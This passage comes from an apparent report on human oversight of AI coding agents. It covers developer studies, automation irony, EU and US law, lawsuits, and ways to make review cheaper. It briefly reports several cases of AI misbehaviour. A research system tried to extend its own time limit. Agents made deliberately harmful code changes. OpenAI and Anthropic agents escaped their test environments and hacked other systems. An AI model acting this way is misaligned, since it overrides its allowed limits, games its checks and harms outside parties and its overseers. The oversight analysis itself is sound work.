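| Intervene | Teach or Manual Fix | The developer either sends the agent a correction or edits the code by hand |
| Learn | Update Assets | The developer saves the lesson in a file that the agent will read next time |

Nobody watched the agent during the waiting stage. One participant used the time to plan the next task, while another did other work or watched YouTube.

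The change to the learning stage may matter more in the long run. Sheridan's supervisor learns from each job. A developer who saves a lesson in a file helps the agent next time, but may soon forget the lesson. One developer in an online discussion had told the agent to record its own mistakes in a file.

Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's stages to the participants before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the two schemes look more alike.

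### What developers still read

Of the studies in this section, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, found the closest supervision. "Vibing" means trusting an AI's code without carefully reviewing it. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

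The developers building new features controlled the design, mostly by writing the plan themselves. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. They liked agents for simple tasks but mostly considered them unsuitable for complex ones, and none said an agent could replace human decision-making. Agents have improved a lot since then, so some of these opinions may have changed.

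Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. The remaining developer wrote the code himself. The people who knew least about the task also read the least code, although with only 13 people this could be a coincidence.

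Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) heard similar accounts when they interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One developer said they usually had to trust the model about software libraries they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit". This review was more than a formality, but someone new to a language may not notice errors in code that looks right.

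The 17 developers supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched an agent while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Developers who did notice a problem partway through often struggled to correct it. One could not redirect the agent and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

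How much the developers reviewed depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on the developer's exact knowledge of how it worked when they made decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a human check has little value.

Review was also slow for reasons that faster agents won't fix. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to read everything again. One developer spent a long time working out how to make a very small change, such as a new font size, in code an agent had written.

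### What developers check instead of the code

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to save time when reviewing:

- An agent that has a good plan will follow it.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the agent's explanation will reveal any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

The first rule shifts developers' effort to before the agent starts. Park and colleagues found the same shift in 102 long Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. Developers listed the files an agent was allowed to change, told it what not to build, and defined in one line what would count as finished. One said that good planning let agents run for days without interruption and return clean code. But plans leave things out, and one of Park and colleagues' 19 participants said that agents fill the gaps by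 guessing and that the guesses become visible only during review.

Developers on Reddit also delegated much of the reviewing to other agents, more than they delegated any other stage of supervision. Some used models from different companies because each tended to miss different problems. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. In the earlier interviews, one developer gave two agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed, though agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to miss the same problems.

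People still discussed reviewing more than any other kind of supervision. Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision in 30 of the Reddit threads. About a third concerned review, 18% planning, and less than 4% fixing code by hand. These figures measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers also chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the sample probably leaves out developers who barely supervise their agents.

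### A right answer by the wrong method

Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how the rule about tests can fail. Passi and Singh observed researchers there who were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent all of them.

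That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was accurate enough to pass. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, found the shortcut only when the team reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same code could have given a badly wrong answer for a different set of flies.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. Ryo's quick check of the data was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. Anyone who knows how flies walk can use this check without reading any code.

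But the plot would not reveal another error that the laboratory encountered. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, the code still runs, but every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes.

Better tests could catch both errors. The team could test the first program on flies that move at very different speeds, and the second on a short hand-labelled video. But someone has to think of an error before they can test for it. An agent may also interfere with the check. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

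A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That is probably true, but the fly experiment shows how much the tests would have to cover.

### Who took part in these studies

Developers who approve all of an agent's work without reading it have little reason to volunteer for studies of oversight, and volunteers may be more careful when a researcher is watching. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had been active on AI-related projects, and 6% replied. Twelve of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Park and colleagues accepted only regular users of agents who could share a project with them.

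The studies can therefore show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Nine of 13 participants reviewed carefully, but it doesn't follow that 70% of all developers read every change. The company records are better evidence of how common careful review is, and they suggest a much lower share.

These studies also describe how developers supervise agents but don't measure how many faults those developers catch. A developer who reads every line may miss a serious fault that another would find with one good test. The one direct result comes from *Coding With "Enemy"*, which found that most developers failed to notice deliberately harmful changes by an agent.

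The studies are also not fully independent. Passi co-wrote both the Microsoft interview study and the laboratory fieldwork study, so their similar descriptions of oversight are unsurprising. Developers in mid-2025 gave agents a few steps at a time, and some in mid-2026 left them running for days, but this doesn't establish a trend because they were different people in different settings.

### Bainbridge's argument

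The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a supervisor may become less able to do the job. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people keep through practice, but the machine now does the work that would have given them that practice. They also have to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than the routine work did.

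Watching is difficult too, because people are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

She also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant would have once run it by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience. This seriously limits what the studies of developers can show. Huang and colleagues' survey respondents had an average of 12.8 years of professional experience, so most of them learned to program long before coding agents existed. Their ability to supervise agents is weak evidence of how well people who learn to program with agents from the start will do it.

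The World Economic Forum essay on oversight applies the same reasoning to AI. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed in front of them. However, that result concerns misplaced trust, which can affect even pilots whose skills are current. The essay includes no measurements of whether supervising AI erodes people's skills.

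Reviewing code may also preserve more skill than watching an autopilot does, since a developer who reads an agent's work carefully still practises reading code. In the earlier model of the "reliability paradox", the loss of skill could be small if people learn a reasonable amount from checking correct work. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to developers who have stopped reading the agent's code.

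### What people understand after using an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent writes for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

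The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own code, and did worse on three of the four types:

| Question | Used the agent | Used the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
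| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is the least relevant to oversight, because people naturally recognise code they typed themselves, and a reviewer does not need to remember which of two equivalent versions is in the program. The gap on what the code is for is more worrying, because a reviewer who misunderstands its purpose can't judge whether it is right. But the groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is perhaps the closest to what a reviewer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

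Next, all the students had to add features to their own program with only the chatbot to help them. The students who had used the agent no longer had a clear advantage. Their score was an estimated four percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

The researchers estimate that starting with better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, while understanding that code less well lowered it by about 20, so the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. This split is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not how well people understood their code.

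Careful review seemed to help. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by sending their next prompt. But these groups had only seven and six people, and the careful students had also done better on a quiz before the experiment. Even the careful students understood their code less well than the average student who had used the chatbot.

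The experiment also suggests that a manager can't tell from work done with an agent which developers could catch the agent's mistakes. Students with the chatbot who did better on the first quiz also built better web pages. Among students with the agent, first-quiz scores made no detectable difference to the web page, though they still predicted how well students understood the code.

The students mostly knew when they did not understand their code, and they preferred the agent anyway. That may have been sensible, since only 16% expected to have to extend their program later. A developer responsible for the code for years has more reason to study it. The students also built a small game with GPT-4.1, an old model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in professional work.

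### Keeping the ability to fix a fault

A second experiment tested whether beginners could fix code after losing access to AI. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared a group without AI, a group with unrestricted AI, and a group that had to pass an "explanation gate" to use AI. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes the second half of what appears to be the same experiment. With the AI switched off, participants had to find and fix a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

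| Group | Score on the first task | Fixed the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| AI, after explaining what they wanted to do | 89% | 16 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 6 of 26 |

Beginners who had to explain themselves kept nearly all the benefit of AI on the first task, and were more than twice as likely as those with unrestricted AI to fix a fault afterwards. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that using AI without thinking does more harm than AI use itself. But the experiment tested only beginners, on one fault soon after the first task, so it can't show whether the benefit of explaining lasts or extends to experienced developers.

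Other results are mixed. In a study described in *Knowledge Markers*, students with an AI tutor or a general chatbot scored better on an exercise than students without AI, but learned no more. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a review of research on teaching programmers, reports that some beginners use generated code to understand the problem, while others come to depend on it and later do worse alone. It also found that struggling beginners often overestimated how well they had done. This overconfidence is more dangerous than the pattern in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, because people who know they don't understand code can ask for help.

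These experiments test understanding and learning over hours, but Bainbridge's argument is about experts who lose a skill over years. Testing it would require following the same developers for much longer.

### Whether reading code is the skill to keep

Perhaps developers should let the skill of reading code fade. Few programmers read the machine code their compilers produce, and software is no worse for it. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge through the team, at a lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, so they could save considerable time.

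A porting project from November 2026 shows that a person may need to direct very little of the technical work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one expert used many agents to move a C compiler, along with the mathematical proof that it works correctly, into the programming language Lean in about six weeks. The original took an estimated several dozen person-years to develop. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, 951 coordinated the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical content, and three gave technical direction.

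Message counts don't measure effort, and one of those three messages could have been decisive. But the expert could safely leave most of the proofs unread because Lean checks every step. A person needs to check only whether the theorems state the right thing, which is a strong argument against preserving the skill of reading proofs line by line, at least in projects like this one.

Most software has no such proof. A compiler also translates exact instructions by fixed rules, whereas an agent has to guess what its instructions left out, and somebody has to notice the bad guesses. Balepur and colleagues' experiment also casts doubt on Monperrus's claim about spreading knowledge. The agent in that experiment summarised its work and showed every change, but the students using it still understood less than those who had written the code.

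The better form of the argument is that developers should keep the skill of judging software, and that reading every line is an inefficient way to judge it. Ryo's plot of the flies' legs, for example, required knowledge of flies instead of code, and it could reveal in seconds an error that might take an hour to find by reading. But a person who could only look at the plot would have missed the shifted video frames.

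Writing good instructions and understanding code may not be separate skills. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who described what they wanted in terms of the code understood the result better than those who pasted in the requirements (74% versus 65%), although the two groups had done about equally well on the first quiz. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 65 of the 99 developers said their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) adds that people may recognise the weaknesses of AI-written code and still lack the skill to address them.

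A direct test would be to train some developers to read code and others to write specifications and tests, plant the same faults in agents' work, and compare how many each group caught. Until then, a little practice could help developers keep their skills and takes little time. The World Economic Forum essay recommends that people regularly work without AI, as pilots fly without the autopilot. One developer on Reddit already does this, periodically rewriting a risky function by hand "just to keep the map in my head".

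## Laws, lawsuits and agreements that keep a person in place

The law requires airlines to fly with two pilots, even though autopilots have done most of the flying for decades and using one pilot would save money. Few firms that use coding agents face a similar rule. The EU AI Act requires human oversight, but that requirement covers almost no software development. Security audits cover far more, but they mainly check that two people approved a change.

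### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended to July 2026, suppliers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch it for faults;
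- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

This is close to the knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention that Passi and Singh call for. But the article sets no limit on how much one person may oversee. A firm could provide a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, then give its reviewer three seconds for each decision. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee effectively in three seconds, but the article gives no number to support the objection.

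Article 14 requires people to check individual results in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border forces from this requirement, although they are among the most likely users.

The Act lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025). It also covers AI in the safety components of regulated products. Software development is not on the list. The European Commission says that AI agents are not a separate category, and that the Act places no obligations on systems outside its risk categories. When it drafted the Act, the Commission estimated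 that 85% of AI systems would fall outside those categories.

Article 14 therefore almost certainly does not require a firm to have anyone oversee agents that write a billing system. *AI Coding Tools EU AI Act Compliance*, a guide from Augment Code, which sells coding agents, interprets the list the same way but notes that the Commission has not explicitly classified coding assistants.

An agent can still become part of a high-risk system. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if the output of each influences a decision. An agent that feeds data to a program ranking job applicants could therefore fall under the rule. If agents only write the ranking program, Article 14 applies to the finished program. Someone must be able to overrule the program's rankings, but the article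 doesn't require anyone to have read the code.

The rule has gaps even where a software fault could do great harm. In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies the rule to a system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about distributing power or shutting down, but not to one that monitors the same kind of grid for cyberattacks, because that system operates separately from the controls. If the second system missed an intruder, the intruder might still reach the controls and cut off the power.

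Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* notes that, under the draft guidelines, involving a person does not change a system's high-risk status, so a firm can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet, so there is no evidence on whether it produces reviewers who catch faults or only reviewers who are present. The article was due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission reviewed the list of areas in May and found no immediate need to change it.

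### Two names on every change

Customers already impose a rule on many software companies about who approves their code. Business buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The software developer James Randall explains in *Someone still has to sign it* that companies are expected to authorise, test and approve their changes under SOC 2. Guidance added in 2022 recommends that nobody approve or test their own work. The guidance isn't binding, but auditors build their tests around it.

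In practice, an auditor samples changes and checks that each has a named person who answers for it and a different named person who approved it. A company fails this check if its agents all submit work through one shared account that nobody answers for. The auditor doesn't check who typed the code, so agents can write all of it as long as each change has those two people.

For an ordinary software company, this pressure is stronger than Article 14, because a buyer can refuse to sign a contract this month, while a breach may be years away. It also partly solves a problem in the two-firm game, where customers could not tell which firm reviewed its code. But the buyer learns only that someone approved the changes. Randall considers this the weakest part of the case for relying on approval, because if people stop reading what they sign, "the audit still passes". A reviewer who must approve 200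 agent-written changes in a 40-hour week has at most 12 minutes for each.

Companies have already stopped requiring a second person to approve one kind of change. Programs such as Dependabot update the outside code that a product depends on, and many teams let these updates merge automatically after the tests pass. Someone approves the policy once, in a settings file, instead of approving each update. Randall argues that little was lost, because nobody had been reading the updates.

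That is a fair defence of automating a formality, but it also shows how a requirement can disappear. People stop reading the changes they approve, and their unread approvals then become an argument for abolishing the requirement. GitHub's decision in September to let Copilot's approval count toward the required number makes it easier to drop human approval for all kinds of code. Auditors don't have to accept a program as the second approver, and their decisions will probably have more effect than the AI Act on how many changes a person still signs.

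Standards for software in aircraft, medical devices and cars are stricter. According to Randall, who has not worked in those industries, the standards require a company to trace each requirement through the code to its tests, with a named engineer responsible at each step. An engineer who has to explain why code exists has more reason to understand it than one who only has to approve it.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

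Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The laws apply mainly to large frontier developers. California's law defines these as companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). None of the three laws covers a company that only uses coding agents.

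| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Must publish and follow a safety framework | yes | yes | yes |
| Must report a critical safety incident within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Needs a yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 |
| Must have a person review agents' work | no | no | no |

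The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" appears in the California and New York laws, but only in the definition of a catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model, acting without meaningful oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A single incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The $1 million leak in the invented billing example would not count, because it is only a thousandth of the damage threshold.

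The nearest thing to a duty of oversight is a requirement that each developer describe how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and then do what it has described. If a developer's framework promises that an engineer will review every change agents make to its monitoring software, the developer would break the law by quietly stopping those reviews. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

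A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. In the earlier example, dropping review saved $52 a change, so a firm would earn back the first fine after about 19,000 changes. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged that many in less than three months. A developer can also avoid the fine by changing its promise, provided it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to make companies disclose that they have ended human review than to keep them from ending it.

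Publication could matter if customers or employees object. But only each state's attorney general can enforce the New York and Illinois laws, as Wilson Sonsini explains, so people harmed by a failure can't use them to claim compensation. The laws therefore do little to make a developer bear the losses that fall on others.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an outside auditor to check each year, from 2028, whether large developers are complying (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If a developer has promised human review, the auditor could discover that nobody is doing it. But an auditor who only counts approvals would not notice if reviewers were approving work without reading it, and SOC 2 auditors can miss this too.

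### Suing after the harm

A lawsuit can make a company pay for a failure without specifying how many people should have been assigned to prevent it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued in November. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta blames the company's poor security practices and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

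The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which was written for AI. A public nuisance is something that harms the community at large, such as a polluted river. The complaint alleges that OpenAI:

- promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but failed to follow its own policies;
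- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later;
- admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The court has not yet ruled on any of this. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's oversight failed at observation.

The complaint also makes the economic argument about external loss, objecting that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. Any penalty could depend on how the court counts violations, because California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

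A company can reduce the risk of a claim about misleading promises by promising less, without supervising its agents any better. Promising less would not protect it from the nuisance claim, because the danger to the public would be the same. A court that accepted the nuisance claim could also order specific changes to OpenAI's monitoring, which might do more for oversight than a fine.

The European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is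 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

The investigations may fail because the AI Act may not cover the tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to them. If they are right, the Act would apply least during testing, which is when a company knows the least about what its agents will do.

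These cases could make the companies that build agents more careful, but they offer little guidance to a firm whose coding agent leaks its customers' records. Randall notes that several AI providers will cover a customer's legal costs if generated code infringes someone's copyright, but none will cover the cost of code that doesn't work. The firm using the agent therefore pays whatever its customers can recover, which may be almost nothing if they can't trace the leak or afford to sue.

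### Slowing down alone or together

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

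*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. A small effect is unsurprising when one company delays one stage of its work and its rivals continue theirs.

The delay could still be useful, because the forecast only estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A company could use six weeks to fix a monitoring system that would otherwise have missed an attack. The 14-day wait also gives people time to look for problems before a new model starts helping to build the next one. A company acting alone can improve its own oversight, but it has little influence over how much time everyone else has before dangerous capabilities arrive.

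Likewise, a firm that keeps its code reviewers protects its own customers even if every rival drops theirs, but it bears the whole cost and its rivals' customers gain nothing. Anthropic's delay is also weak evidence that a typical software firm could withstand a similar one, because a company near the front of its field can give up six weeks more easily than most.

An agreement would remove the disadvantage of going first, but it might be illegal. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit that chatbot subscribers filed against the four companies on September 18. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect agreed not to compete by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman,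 OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The suit only alleges an agreement, and several executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed to one. But the conflict it raises is real. In the two-firm game, an agreement to keep review would have left customers better off overall, yet they would have seen only the higher price.

American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who defend agreements to limit competition on safety grounds. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify a ban on price competition by claiming that competition was dangerous. Competitors have generally had more freedom to write technical safety standards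 together, so a shared standard for reviewing high-risk code would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to release software more slowly.

Governments may settle some of the uncertainty. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government can also pass a law requiring the same review of every firm, which removes the advantage of skipping review and doesn't require competitors to make an agreement.

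### Why airliners still have two pilots

Aviation has kept some required crew members and removed others. Large airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. American regulators required one on any aircraft above a certain weight. In the 1960s they replaced that rule with a test of whether two pilots could safely handle the workload.

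Regulators approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but the main pilots' union insisted on a third. United Airlines flew its 737s with three pilots through the 1970s, although the third had little to do. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that a third crew member would not make the new generation of jets safer. The union accepted the finding, and airlines gradually eliminated the third position as they replaced their older aircraft.

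The requirement for a second pilot has survived a similar challenge. Manufacturers and some airlines wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which would reduce the crew needed on long flights. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations* (2025), concluded that with current cockpits nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep unnoticed, nobody would be there to catch a mistake, and the other pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking.

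The burden of proof was decisive because those who wanted to remove a pilot had to show that flying with one would be equally safe. The study didn't have to show that it would cause crashes. With code review, a manager who wants to keep a reviewer usually has to show what the reviewer prevents, which is very hard when the reviewer catches a dangerous change once in several years.

Other conditions also help keep the second pilot in place. An inspector can count the people in a cockpit, and the rule binds every airline, so none gains by being first to break it. If a second pilot costs $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 passengers, each passenger pays only $2 an hour. Crashes make news around the world, and the pilots' own lives are at risk. Pilots' unions also campaigned against removing the second pilot, and they had jobs to protect as well as passengers.

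A person required in a cockpit can still be close to a formality. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Europe's aviation safety agency then recommended that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant could be the second person. The attendant could open the door or call for help, but couldn't fly the aircraft and might not recognise a dangerous setting. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide, after assessing the risks, whether to keep the practice, and German airlines dropped it the next year.

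### Where trains lost their drivers

Metro operators removed drivers where they could eliminate the hazards that drivers watched for. Paris opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998. By the end of 2012 it had also converted Line 1, which dates from 1900, after fitting the platforms with doors that keep people off the track. Staff in a control centre still watch the trains and can stop them. Human oversight moved from one person per train to a few people for the whole line. This worked because much less could go wrong on each train.

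In London, by contrast, trains on the Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since the line opened in 1968, but each still carries an operator who works the doors and starts the train. The stations have no platform doors, so someone still needs to see whether a passenger is caught or has fallen.

A few software projects, such as the compiler project with its automatic proof checker, resemble Line 1. Most software is more like the Victoria line. Agents can write the code, but tests don't cover every hazard, and the uncovered ones remain if the person is removed.

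Software development also lacks the shared duties that keep the second pilot from becoming a formality. Usually one pilot flies while the other handles the radio, works through checklists and monitors the first, and the two regularly swap roles. This keeps both in practice, and if one stopped doing the work, the other would notice within minutes. A developer whose only duty is to approve changes can go a year without reading them before anyone finds out.

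## Ways to make human oversight cost less

A software firm's review costs rise with every change its agents write, unlike the cost of a second pilot, which an airline can spread across its passengers. If agents write 1,000 changes a week and a person spends 20 minutes reading each one, review takes 333 hours, the full working week of about eight people. A firm can reduce those hours in several ways, but each leaves some faults without a human check.

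| Arrangement | What the person still does | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review by level of risk | Reads the changes most likely to do harm | Most checks on changes that look safe |
| Random sampling | Reads a fixed share of the other changes | The chance to catch most one-off faults |
| Approving specifications and tests | Decides what the software must do and how to test it | Knowledge of how the code works |
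| Machine review with referral | Decides the cases the machine doubts | Faults the machine confidently approves |
| Formal proof | Checks that the proof is about the right thing | Protection against anything the proof leaves out |
| Limits on what agents may change | Sets permissions and approves releases | Some of the agents' speed and usefulness |

### Risk tiers and random samples

The firm could have people read the riskiest 50 changes for an hour each and a random 10% of the other 950 for 20 minutes each. That takes about 82 hours, a quarter of the original time. The riskiest changes get three times as much review time as before, but 855 changes a week go unread.

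Suppose reviewers catch half of the faults in what they read. A single fault outside the risky group then has a 5% chance of being caught, down from 50% if people read everything. If the agents repeat the same fault in 20 of those changes, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

As in the earlier example of a shared fault, the figure drops to about 44% if the reviewers have only an even chance of ever recognising the fault. Sampling can reveal recurring faults but is likely to miss a disastrous one that occurs only once.

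A random sample also helps the firm estimate what share of its unread changes are faulty, though this takes a long time when faults are rare. After ten weeks of samples without a fault, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than about one unread change in 160 was faulty. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in 2,000, as in the earlier billing example, it would need almost two and a half years of samples without a fault.

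Osmani recommends that teams review a sample of changes and match the depth of each review to how much harm the change could do, whoever wrote it. This advice is based on experience, and measured results for random sampling of agents' code are hard to find.

There is more evidence on risk tiers. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that decides which changes can merge without a human reader. Most agent-written changes have to pass three layers:

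1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law. For some agents, the rules also exclude any type of task that caused a production incident in the past 60 days.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a threshold continue.
3. A language model reads the code. It must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

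If a change fails any layer, it goes to a person. Otherwise, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta's automated review system has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures can't show that machine review is as good as human review, because the system only accepts changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Meta could test this by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

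Meta gives the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If the firm with 1,000 changes used that score, reviewers would spend an hour on each of the 100 flagged changes and sample a tenth of the rest. This would take 130 hours, about 40% of the time needed to read everything. They would catch about 32% of the dangerous changes, compared with 50% if they read everything.

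Firms can also relax the threshold. Meta moved its own from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports no rise in incidents. One organisation within Meta has set the threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score hardly screens them. A firm could therefore end most of its human review by relaxing the threshold, without announcing it.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that the main danger of risk tiers is that the system may label a high-risk change as low-risk, letting it skip careful review. Random sampling complements risk tiers by giving people a regular chance to catch these mistakes before they cause harm.

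### Approving specifications and tests instead of code

Some developers read the plan and the test results but not the code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, an engineer who releases about 40 pull requests a day by writing detailed plans, letting agents work for hours and running automated checks before anything merges. Chen works alone and has no old system to maintain, so a mistake does less damage than it would at a large company.

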